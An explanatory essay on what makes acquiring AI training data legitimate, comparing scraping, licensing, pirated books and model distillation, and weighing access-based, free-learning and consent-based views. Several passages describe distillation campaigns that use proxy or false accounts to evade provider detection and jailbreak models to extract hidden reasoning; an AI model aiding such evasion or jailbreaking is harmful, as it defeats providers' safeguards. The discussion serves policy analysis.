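# What makes the acquisition of AI training data legitimate

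## How training data is obtained and what is in dispute

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained them mostly on web pages, books and articles, generally without asking the writers. Some of these companies now object when rivals train on their models' answers. In February 2026 the US company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers from its model Claude for this purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found that commentators quickly pointed to Anthropic's own data collection. The US government faces a similar charge. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, contrasts a Justice Department brief of September 2026, which defended OpenAI's training on copyrighted text as fair use (the US rule that permits some copying without permission), with Washington's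 view of Chinese training on US models' answers as a "malicious attack". In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepts training on another model's answers as a legitimate method in general, but objects to false accounts and breaches of its terms of service, the contract for using a provider's website or model. The open question is whether a single principle can separate legitimate from illegitimate ways of getting training data and apply equally to every company.

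### What training data does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to calculate the probability of each possible next word in a text. During training, a program has the model predict each word in a passage from the words before it, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text, and the developer can run it without the passages. A second stage, post-training, uses much smaller collections of data to make the model follow instructions and solve problems.

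Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that the datasets of leading developers contain collections of several trillion words scraped from the internet and other sources, examples that people write with care for particular uses, rankings that compare one AI answer with another, and text written by AI models. Toner explains that the amount of good data strongly affects how capable a model becomes, so researchers favour methods that produce such data automatically.

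### Six routes

Most of the raw text comes from scraping, which means using an automated program to copy web pages in bulk. The program, called a crawler, opens a page, saves the text, then follows the links and does the same on each new page. A site owner who objects can publish an opt-out, a statement that the content is not for crawling or for training. This is often a file named robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, but it does not stop a crawler from reading them.

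Developers can also pay for licensed text, which is human writing they have permission to use on agreed conditions. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) reported an AI licensing deal between the New York Times and Amazon. Some institutions are on both sides of this market. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who want scholarly writing to train AI on, and MIT publishing units that hope to profit from outsiders who want MIT's scholarly writing.

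Another disputed source is shadow libraries, websites that distribute books and articles without the rights holders' permission. At a US Senate hearing in July 2025, Senator Josh Hawley accused Meta and Anthropic of downloading from them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit in which authors accused it of doing so. According to Lichtenberg, this came to around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works.

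The other routes yield outputs, meaning text written by a model. Developers routinely train on the outputs of their own models. Toner notes, for example, that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Developers also train on licensed outputs, which the provider permits others to train on. These can come from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download under a licence that may carry conditions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models at the institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026) that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight ones. He adds in *How distillation is used today* (2026) that good open-weight models remove the need to use Claude or GPT as a source.

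Finally, a developer can use the outputs of a rival's closed model as training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and others sell access to their models through an API, which lets programs send requests and receive answers. Their terms generally forbid customers to use this access to build competing language models. Researchers use these APIs openly. *SODA* (2026), a study of training methods, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, accessed only through its API, to improve smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

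### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In everyday use the word has narrowed. An NPR host introducing Ruwitch (2026), *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, defined it as "using someone else's AI to train your AI", which leaves out the routine case of a company distilling its own models.

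The routine case of training one model on another's outputs came first. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, wanted to serve many users with models that needed little computation, but the best predictions came from very large models or from groups of models averaged together. They trained a small model to match the large one's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. An image model may assign only a tiny probability that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but that is still many times greater than the probability it assigns to a carrot. These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" lacks.

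The same holds for text. Suppose three pens cost $2 and a teacher model is asked what twelve cost. It gives 90 per cent probability to $8, which is right, 9 per cent to $18, which comes from inverting the ratio, and 1 per cent to $24, which comes from charging $2 for every pen. A student model trained to match these probabilities learns which mistakes are likely as well as the right answer, whereas an answer key would give it only $8.

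Small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature, *T*. A model first computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities *q*:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1, the probabilities for the pen question are 90, 9 and 1 per cent. At *T* = 2, the same scores give about 70, 22 and 7 per cent. The student trains to match these softer probabilities at *T* = 2, then runs at *T* = 1 after training.

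In the 2015 experiments, a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits. In speech recognition, a single network trained this way kept more than 80 per cent of the gain in accuracy that came from averaging ten models.

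To match a teacher's probabilities in full, a developer needs access to the teacher's internals, which it has when it distils its own model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one model is both teacher and student. As teacher it receives a problem with the worked solution, as student it receives only the problem, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. An outsider typically works with what *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a black-box teacher, which returns text but not its probabilities or parameters. As Toner stresses, distillation through an API cannot copy a model outright, because the parameter file never leaves the owner. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities from its text, and three forms of this are now common.

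The simplest method uses prompt-and-answer pairs. The developer sends the pen question, stores it with the reply "$8", and trains the student to produce that reply. This loses the 9 per cent and 1 per cent probabilities, although a developer who asked a hundred times would recover some of that information from occasional wrong answers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes this method as the dominant approach and the basis of many open models.

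Reasoning traces also show the working, such as that twelve pens make four lots of three, and four lots at $2 cost $8. From this a student can learn a method that works for other prices. Traces make the data far longer. By the approximate figures in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 2023 held 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, or about 190 tokens a prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens, or about 8,300 a prompt. Even the larger dataset is under 1 per cent of the size of the trillions of words that developers scrape. Companies usually hide a model's full reasoning from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers. A trace may therefore be something that the provider never meant to sell.

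Pairs and traces both train the student on the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Using a model as a grader avoids this problem. If the student answers $18 to the pen question, the teacher gives it a low mark and notes that the ratio is upside down, and training then makes that line of working less probable. The student learns from the marks on its own work and does not need to imitate the teacher's sentences. Anthropic lists grading tasks of this kind among the requests it attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

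Grading every attempt takes many requests. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* studies a way to avoid this, in which a separate model, the critic, scores the student's attempts while the developer reuses stored teacher answers. Engineers call such methods adversarial because the student trains against a critic that learns to tell its text from the teacher's. The US government and AI companies use "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale distillation of a rival's model without permission. The two senses are easy to confuse. Gizmodo, reporting an accusation of unauthorized distillation, explained "adversarial" as a purely technical term, whereas the Frontier Model Forum contrasts "adversarial distillation" with "authorized distillation", which takes place inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence.

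### Nine cases

The cases below cover all six routes. Several differ from a neighbouring case in only one respect, so a principle that treats the two differently has to be based on that difference.

1. **An unrestricted public page.** Anyone can open it without an account, and the owner has published no objection to crawlers.
2. **A public page whose owner refuses crawlers.** The page is just as open to readers, but an opt-out asks AI developers not to take it.
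3. **A pirated book.** The developer downloads it from a shadow library.
4. **A licensed archive.** A publisher supplies its past articles under a contract that covers training.
5. **The developer's own model's outputs.** A company trains a small model on the answers of its large one.
6. **Licensed outputs of an open-weight model.** The licence lets others train on what the model produces.
7. **A rival's outputs bought openly.** The developer pays for API access under its own name, and the terms of service contain a clause forbidding competing models.
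8. **A rival's outputs obtained through false accounts.** The answers and the clause are those of case 7, but the developer lies about who it is.
9. **A rival's outputs that users posted publicly.** Customers of the rival put its answers on open web pages, and a crawler copies the pages.

Case 9 arises because people paste chatbot answers into forums, blogs and code repositories, usually with no label that a program could rely on. A crawler collects these answers along with everything else, so a developer that trains on the scraped data also trains on a rival's outputs. This could be called accidental distillation, but definitions differ. The Frontier Model Forum defines distillation as learning to replicate a model's abilities "by training on its outputs", regardless of how the outputs were obtained, so accidental collection could count. In Toner's account of current practice, distillation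 means prompting a model to get training data from it, which a developer that only scrapes has not done.

Deliberate distillation can also become hard to trace. In Interconnects, Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT's answers to train a small model that converts PDF files into clean text. The developer runs that model on many documents, then trains a new model, often from scratch, on the converted text. Humans may have written almost all of that text, with GPT only helping to train the tool that transcribed it. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT but does not answer.

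## The view that the means of access decide

Most of the companies and officials who object to the distillation of US models accept the technique itself. Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used false accounts, broken its terms and evaded its policy of not selling access to Claude in China. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation "legitimate and useful" but condemns unauthorized access. On this view, a developer may learn from anything it has obtained properly, and the acquisition is wrong if it involves deceit, evasion or a broken agreement.

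### The argument

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, makes the fullest case for this view from outside the companies. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Washington to sanction laboratories that use fake accounts to extract a competitor's answers. Developers that train on the open internet, or on models released for others to build on, should count as fair competition. In steps, the argument runs:

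1. Learning from a text, or from a model's answers, does not in itself wrong anyone.
2. The owner of a service may choose whom to serve and on what conditions.
3. A developer wrongs the owner if it gets access by lying about who it is, by getting round a block, or by breaking a condition it accepted.
4. A developer that gets data by wronging the source has acquired that data illegitimately.
5. Nothing else makes an acquisition illegitimate.

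So the means of access decide whether an acquisition is legitimate.

Industry practice supports the claim that learning is harmless in itself. *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. Similarly, a cook may eat at a rival's restaurant every night and work out how the chef makes the sauce, but it would be wrong to get the same recipe by taking a job in the rival's kitchen under a false name.

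The view has two practical attractions. It does not depend on anyone owning a model's answers, which is useful because, as Fedasiuk points out, US copyright requires a human author. It also bases the dispute on facts that someone can check. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and researchers disagreed about whether the release dates allowed it. Account records can show who asked for the answers without anyone having to work out what Kimi K3 learned from them. So far the accusers hold those records, so Fedasiuk wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body,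 or an independent equivalent to be able to verify an attack.

The claim that nothing else matters is the hardest of the five to defend. The first four steps show only that bad access is enough to make an acquisition illegitimate. A developer might get honest access to data that it still has no right to use.

### Complaints that go beyond access

The companies and the White House rarely object to the means of access alone. In February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees using methods to circumvent its restrictions. But OpenAI also wrote that nobody may use its outputs to make "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", a rule that a customer with an honest account can break. OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek was trying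 to "free-ride" on US companies' work, reported by Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, doesn't depend on the means of access either. Anthropic similarly objects that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities quickly and cheaply, which is also true when a developer distils an open-weight model with permission.

The Frontier Model Forum separates authorized from adversarial distillation mainly by permission. It says adversarial distillation "often" involves covert or indirect access and "often" breaches the provider's terms, so neither is strictly required. This leaves some cases unclassified, such as a developer who openly buys answers from a closed model under a contract that does not mention training. That developer would have no permissive licence, but would not have deceived anyone or broken a promise.

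On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a memorandum, known as NSTM-4, to the heads of US federal departments. In it, as quoted by Asia Times, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and of jailbreaking models, which means prompting them to ignore their restrictions, to expose proprietary information. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments in response. The government would share information with US AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices for spotting and countering such campaigns, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

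In July, after the release of Kimi K3, Kratsios drew the line more explicitly. He said that legitimate distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models plays "a vital role" in open innovation, while "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" is unacceptable. Only the word "covert" concerns access, and the rest describes the operation's size and purpose, so it is unclear whether a large but open purchase would be acceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes the accepted category as distillation that is small in scale or authorized, and the condemned category as industrial-scale distillation that relies on fraudulent accounts, evasion or violations of terms. On that reading, breaking the same clause could be normal business for a small customer and theft for a large one. The difference would be scale, which may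 matter to the harm but is not a means of access.

The Center for a New American Security adds a nationality condition. Its definition of adversarial distillation covers only models built for a foreign adversary, or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction, so it would exclude a US company that used false accounts to take answers from a US rival's model. The restriction makes sense in a paper on national security, but a general principle about access would have to cover the US company too.

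### Lying, getting round a block and breaking a term

The Center's definition of unauthorized access does not distinguish circumventing "technical, contractual, identity-verification, or geographic controls" from using false credentials. These are different wrongs, and some cases involve only one of them.

Case 8 differs from case 7 in that the developer lies about its identity, getting a rival's answers through false accounts instead of buying them under its own name. How much the lie matters depends on what the provider would have done if it had known the truth. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that gave its real name and location would not have got access. A US developer could have opened an account honestly, so a false name would only have hidden who it was, giving it more time before the provider noticed that it was breaking the clause on competing models.

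It can also be unclear who lied. Anthropic reports that the Chinese laboratories used commercial services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. A laboratory might tell such a reseller who it is, and the reseller would then deceive Anthropic. If the laboratory knows that Anthropic will not sell to it directly, its own wrong is getting around that refusal.

A block is anything that actually keeps someone out, such as a password, a limit on requests or a closed account. In case 7 the provider sells to the developer willingly, so there is no block on opening the account. Case 8 involves a block only if the provider had shut that developer out, for example by excluding its country or closing an earlier account. A paying customer that jailbreaks a model to get reasoning the provider hides has also got round a block, even though it hasn't lied about who it is.

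US law gives this distinction some weight. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains how the distinction applies under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a user had entered a part of a system that was off limits to them, and held that an improper purpose did not make permitted access unlawful. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Breaking a website's terms is therefore not generally enough to violate this law, but using false accounts to return after a provider has cut off access might be.

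Both cases involve a breach of contract. The developer in case 7 gives its real name and pays the price, but then does what the contract forbids. Whether a court would enforce the clause is a separate question. Some writers treat this breach as the serious wrong. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms, and calls the result "IP theft at scale". Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies went further in testimony in May 2025, urging Congress to make intentional distillation in breach of terms a crime, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Under such a law, the developer in case 7 would be a criminal despite using its real name, and the false accounts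 in case 8 would only make the offence worse.

Fedasiuk distinguishes breaking a user agreement, which is usually a civil matter, from fabricated identities and systematic evasion, which can bring in criminal law. The distinction is sound because a provider that has been lied to about who its customer is cannot ask what the customer is doing, close the account or sue until it finds out. Case 8 is worse than case 7 because the lie also prevents the provider from enforcing its other conditions.

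### Policing access without owning answers

Sokhansanj uses the same distinction to support a narrower policy of acting against fraudulent access without creating a new property right in what models produce. Someone who distills a model never downloads its parameters, and the model's answers have no human author. Breaching the terms of service doesn't make distillation theft either, since by that logic breaking any website's terms would be theft.

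The proposed measures all concern access. AI companies would share information with one another and with the government about fraudulent accounts and the networks behind them. Coordination among competitors can violate antitrust law, so Sokhansanj suggests official guidance or a narrow exemption. The government could also help companies bring anti-hacking cases against those who evade a cutoff. Sanctions remain possible, though Sokhansanj expects them to punish distillation better than they stop it. Stronger measures would wait until CAISI had studied how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities. Much of this overlaps with NSTM-4. Sokhansanj disagrees with those who want to extend trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret, to distillation itself. Fedasiuk thinks that law fits the fraudulent campaigns, but Sokhansanj doubts that a model's ordinary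 answers, available to anyone with an account, can be secret.

A rule against fraud applies to the people who commit it or help with it, while a property right in a model's answers could bind anyone who later used them. In case 9, customers post a rival model's answers on public web pages and a crawler copies the pages. The developer running the crawler has deceived no one, so a rule against fraud would not apply to it, but an owner of the answers might be able to demand that it get permission. Sokhansanj also worries about concentrated power. The leading companies trained on "the commons of human knowledge" and benefited from open-source software and published research. If they could also stop others from learning from their models, capabilities and money would concentrate further in a few firms.

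The drawback of this restraint is that case 7 becomes a private dispute. A rich competitor could buy answers under its own name until the provider noticed, and would then risk at most a closed account and perhaps a lawsuit. Such buying is also hard to detect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, compared separating unauthorized distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Anthropic concedes that a typical prompt from distillation campaigns may look harmless on its own, and that the campaigns become recognizable when the same narrow request arrives tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts. An honest customer with one account and a lot of repetitive work would produce some of that pattern, so volume alone is weak evidence of fraud.

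### Public pages and private accounts

Scrapers ignore refusals too. In case 2 a developer takes a site's pages although the owner has published an opt-out asking AI developers not to. In case 7 a customer trains a competing model although the AI company's contract forbids it. Both owners have refused in writing, and both developers may know it. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, accepts that any serious treatment must address how US laboratories scraped the internet for their own training data.

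The usual reply is that a public page is open to everyone, while a provider grants an account on conditions. Fedasiuk, arguing that a model's behaviour can be a trade secret, describes access to leading models as "authenticated, paid, rate-limited, and restricted under terms of service". This description also bears on the scraping objection. A web server sends a public page to any program that requests it, without requiring identification or agreement to terms. The opt-out in case 2 is a request rather than an agreement like an API contract, and a developer that scrapes the page has not lied, bypassed a block or signed anything.

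That answers the objection as far as lying and blocks are concerned. If a site refuses AI crawlers and a developer gives its crawler a false name to get in, the developer does what the false account holder does in case 8. Getting past a paywall is the same kind of wrong as getting past a ban on an API account. Anyone who condemns the Chinese laboratories on these grounds also has to condemn a US scraper that uses a false name or gets past a paywall.

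The reply is weaker for broken terms. If the wrong in case 7 is ignoring a known refusal, the scraper in case 2 commits it too. If the wrong is breaking a promise, the scraper does not commit it, because it never made one. But then case 7 is an ordinary breach of contract, and it is hard to see why a government should call it theft. Anyone who calls the paying customer a thief and the scraper a fair competitor needs to point to a difference between them other than the means of access.

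The access view also makes it easier for some parties than others to set conditions on use. An AI company already bills its customers through accounts, so it can easily add terms. A newspaper or blogger who puts every page behind a login loses readers. Publishing an opt-out lets them refuse crawlers while staying open to readers, but it has no force under the access view. A defender can reasonably answer that writers who choose publicity must accept what comes with it. But this goes beyond the claim that nobody should lie or break in, and writers who first published before anyone trained language models on web pages did not knowingly choose to expose their work to that use.

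Pirated books, case 3, are a bigger problem for the access view. Anyone can download books from a shadow library, so a developer can get them without lying, getting round a block or breaking a contract. Yet few people who hold the access view would call this legitimate. Fedasiuk considers the comparison with Anthropic's settlement with authors and replies that the authors could go to a US court, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic. This gives the US government a reason to act on Anthropic's behalf, but it does not make the way Anthropic got the books any better than the way Moonshot allegedly got the answers. To condemn the download, defenders of the access view have to add that access must come from someone entitled to give it. For a book, that entitlement comes from copyright, which is a right in the text itself, so legitimacy no longer depends only on the means of access.

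## The view that learning from any readable text is free

A second view is that copyright can stop someone from reprinting a text but does not cover what a reader learns from it. The access view's case against pirated books depends on copyright, which this second view narrows. On the second view, it makes no difference whether the reader is a person or a program, or whether the text came from a novelist or a chatbot. Scraping a newspaper's site and distilling a rival's model are then the same activity, and both are permitted.

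### The argument

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey make the main legal argument for this view in *Fair Learning*. They write that people and machines often copy an author's expression only to get at the ideas in it. A program learning to recognise stop signs needs photographs of stop signs, but does not need the photographer's choice of lighting. Copyright leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use, so Lemley and Casey think this kind of copying should count as fair use.

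A model's answers are readable text too, so this view would also cover learning from them. Suppose a retired teacher explains on a forum why twelve pens cost $8, and Claude gives a paying customer the same explanation. A student model can learn the same reasoning from either. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, asks whether a fair-use defence of training must also apply to distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. On copyright alone, distillation is easier to defend than training on the post, because the retired teacher owns the post's wording and US law doesn't recognise anyone as the author of Claude's answer.

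Developers need training examples that nobody has written yet, and one way to get them is to prompt a model. Engineers call the result synthetic data, and RLHF Book covers distillation under that heading. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes distillation as a "data engine", in which a model writes answers, compares them or checks another model's work. On this view, a developer who asks Claude for a thousand pen problems is using a tool, much as a calculator company might use a rival's calculator to check its new product's sums.

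Learning from a rival's product is also ordinary competition. In *AI distillation and the law* (Monash Lens), Ridoan Karim compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a firm studies a finished product to find out how it works. US courts have allowed this for software when the aim was to learn what a program does. Karim imagines a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and builds a shorter course from them. The professor's hard work does not make this theft, because US copyright does not protect effort alone. Karim admits that it feels wrong when a rival can reproduce 80 or 90 per cent of a model's performance by asking it questions.

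Case 7 is difficult because the developer bought answers under a contract that forbids competing models. The lecture comparison leaves this out, since the professor lectures to the public. Someone who thinks the student may build the course could still think that a student who promised not to should keep the promise.

Rules against learning might also protect the largest companies from competition. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, makes this argument about scraping. He defends training as fair use and agrees with the Justice Department that, if developers needed licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. A ruling against fair use would then entrench the biggest AI companies and put everyone else out of business, including the makers of open-weight models. Noble, of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF),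 likewise argues that copyright gives the most powerful companies more control over creators and competitors.

In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson likewise argues that clauses against distillation hold back the firms that obey them. US makers of open-weight models have to follow the leading companies' terms of service, which forbid distillation, so they wait for Chinese companies to distil US models and then train on the Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, a US company, used Chinese models in this way to start one stage of its own model's training.

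One objection is that if rivals can learn this cheaply, nobody will pay to build the first model. Thompson replies that a model costs money to run even when its parameters are free. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's Sol costs $30, but K3 reportedly needs many more tokens for the same work. The first company to reach a given level of ability has months to cut the cost of running its model before rivals catch up, so it can still profit when prices fall. This is a forecast, and Thompson says the analysis does not yet apply because demand for the best models exceeds the supply of computing power.

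### Who defends both halves

Thompson wants the United States to pass a law that declares the collection of training data fair use and bars terms of service that forbid distillation. The law would protect AI companies from authors' copyright claims, and in return others could learn from their models. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, endorses the argument and mocks OpenAI's and Anthropic's complaints. Willison (2026), a software developer, finds the proposal interesting partly because it addresses the hypocrisy of companies that train on unlicensed data but forbid distillation of their own models.

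Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup investor Y Combinator, took a similar position in September 2026. Tan said "I would do nothing" about Chinese distillation of US models, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026) reports that Tan regards the leading models as a kind of public good because public knowledge went into them, and thinks their makers should protect themselves through pricing. Tan also has an interest in the outcome, since 149 of the 196 startups at Y Combinator's latest showcase worked on machine learning or AI, and many would presumably gain from cheaper models.

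Both men sometimes narrow the freedom to serve the national interest. Thompson's law would cover US companies "at a minimum", and Tan floated an "American distillation regime". But if nobody owns ideas, a laboratory in Beijing is as free to learn from Claude as one in Boston. Congress might have good reasons to free only US companies, but the argument about ideas doesn't support that limit.

The US government defends the view for copyrighted text but not for answers from a rival's model. Masnick's position is less clear. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he describes distillation as "not quite the same thing" as training on whatever text a company can find, but "functionally similar". He calls the charge of theft "rich", given that Anthropic itself built a library of pirated books. He is accusing Anthropic of inconsistency, which a company could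 resolve either by treating both practices as free or by accepting limits on both.

Vincent, in *live by the free content for training*, noticed the same inconsistency in January 2025. He compared an AI company that enforced its terms to someone driving alone illegally in a carpool lane and trying to arrest another driver for doing the same. But he hoped for the opposite remedy, with more disclosure of training data and collective action by the people who create it. Pointing out hypocrisy therefore does little to support the free-learning view unless it is also true that nobody owns what a text teaches.

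Lambert argues more from consequences than from rights. He objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it ties a standard research technique to hacking and fraud. He says AI companies have rarely enforced the clauses that forbid building competing models. He worries about a bill in Congress, White House action and congressional scrutiny of US companies that build on Chinese models. Even if no law bans open models, legal uncertainty and paperwork could drive out small contributors. Western academics and smaller companies would lose most, because they rely on Chinese open-weight models and replacements would take at least six months to build and win users.

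Lambert also repeats a suggestion from Kevin Xu, who writes about technology and investment, that a crackdown could backfire. Chinese companies that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, but cutting them off could force them to. In a podcast with Florian Brand, *Open models recap*, Lambert said he would like to support making distillation legal for US companies. But he rejected Thompson's claim that distillation has become more important to training, partly because people who want a crackdown could use it as evidence.

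### Pirated books and false accounts

Taken literally, the view permits case 3, since a pirated book is as readable as a bought one. Bracha, a law professor, argues that copying strictly for training uses nothing that copyright protects, because nobody will read the copy for its expression. He calls making such a copy "an irrelevant physical fact". If he is right, it is hard to see why it should matter under copyright law whether the developer got the book from a shop or a shadow library.

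This argument covers training on books, but not keeping them for staff to consult. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* describes how the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted the training as fair use but held Anthropic liable for its library of pirated books.

A defender can similarly separate the ideas in a book from the copy. A student may use everything a textbook teaches and still have to pay for the textbook. The developer in case 3 would then owe the rights holders for taking the books, but nothing for what its model learned. This seems the better version of the view, and it fits Masnick, who defends the training and still faults Anthropic for its pirate library. But it changes the rule, because developers may now learn only from text they obtained lawfully, and copyright again decides which copies of a book count as lawfully obtained.

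This view can more easily exclude the use of false accounts (case 8). Lambert would call what some Chinese laboratories do "jailbreaking" or "abuse" and keep the word "distillation" for the technique. Karim's comparison with reverse engineering assumes lawful access, and Sokhansanj's proposals target fraudulent access.

The free-learning view differs from the access view even if it includes a rule against fraud. On the access view, a developer that lies to get data has acquired the data illegitimately. A defender of free learning can say that the lie wronged the provider, which may close the account or sue, but that the developer did not steal what its model learned, just as someone who sneaks into an algebra class does not steal the algebra. On this view, anyone who later uses the model does nothing wrong. This matters to Lambert, who fears a US ban on open-weight models whose makers used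 distillation.

The view is weakest on deterrence, because a laboratory that can keep its model may treat the penalty for false accounts as a business cost. A defender could propose heavier penalties, based on the number of accounts or the value of the service taken, which would still leave the model's later users alone. These penalties would be difficult to collect from a company in another country, but it would also be difficult to make that company delete a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

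The two views also differ on case 7, where the developer buys a rival's answers under its own name. On the access view, the developer is wrong to break its promise. A defender of free learning thinks no provider should be able to demand that promise, and Thompson's law would void the clause.

The view also needs a limit on what counts as readable. Lambert says that nobody should be able to get information a developer did not mean to reveal, such as a model's hidden reasoning. He says that Chinese laboratories jailbreak Claude and GPT to extract this reasoning, but Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full private reasoning. If Lambert is right, some of the most useful data in the dispute was never on sale, and an argument about text that any customer can read does not excuse taking it.

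### Whether a company must serve its competitors

The freedom to learn does not by itself oblige anyone to teach. Karim's student may use the notes from a public lecture but cannot make the professor give another lecture or admit them to a private seminar. A provider could likewise accept that its customers may train on its answers and still limit the number of requests, show less of the model's reasoning or refuse to sell to a rival.

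This leaves a gap in Thompson's proposal. A law that voids clauses against distillation would help an open-weight developer only if providers kept selling to it. A provider that could no longer enforce such a clause could turn away known competitors at sign-up. Some of them might then lie about who they were, which would turn case 7 into case 8.

Congress could close the gap by making providers serve competitors, but that would be a much larger intervention than stopping them from restricting what customers learn. It would require an argument about market power, since ideas can be free without Anthropic having to answer a rival's questions. Tan's suggestion of pricing avoids compulsion, but a price high enough to discourage distillation would also drive away ordinary customers with large workloads. The provider could avoid this by charging competitors more, but it would have to know who they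 were.

Authors who want the public to read them cannot protect themselves with prices or closed accounts. The EFF also opposes changes to internet standards that would restrict automated access to the open web. The same rule would therefore harm a blogger more than it harmed OpenAI.

A defender can reply that writers have always published for readers who might learn from them and compete with them. But a human reader does not usually start by copying the whole work. *Unfair Learning* (2025) stresses that AI companies build their training sets by copying billions of web pages, most of them under copyright and often without permission.

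## The view that training needs the source's consent

On the consent view, a developer may train on a text only if the person or company behind it has agreed to that use. It is not enough that the text was public or that the developer obtained it without deception. If a developer has to copy billions of pages to build a model, their writers might reasonably expect to be asked first. People usually invoke this view on behalf of novelists and newspapers, but it would also seem to cover Anthropic, which tells competitors not to train on Claude.

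### Control, pay and scale

The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, publishes model clauses for book contracts that bar any AI use of a work without the author's consent. The clauses treat each AI use as a separate right, which the author can license for fair pay. Authors already sell film and translation rights separately, so a novelist who agrees to a paperback has not agreed to a film. In October 2026 the Guild asked writers to oppose an Australian plan to let companies train AI models on authors' work without a licence. According to the Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books*, the plan would cover authors from every country, so a novelist in Ohio could not refuse training in Australia.

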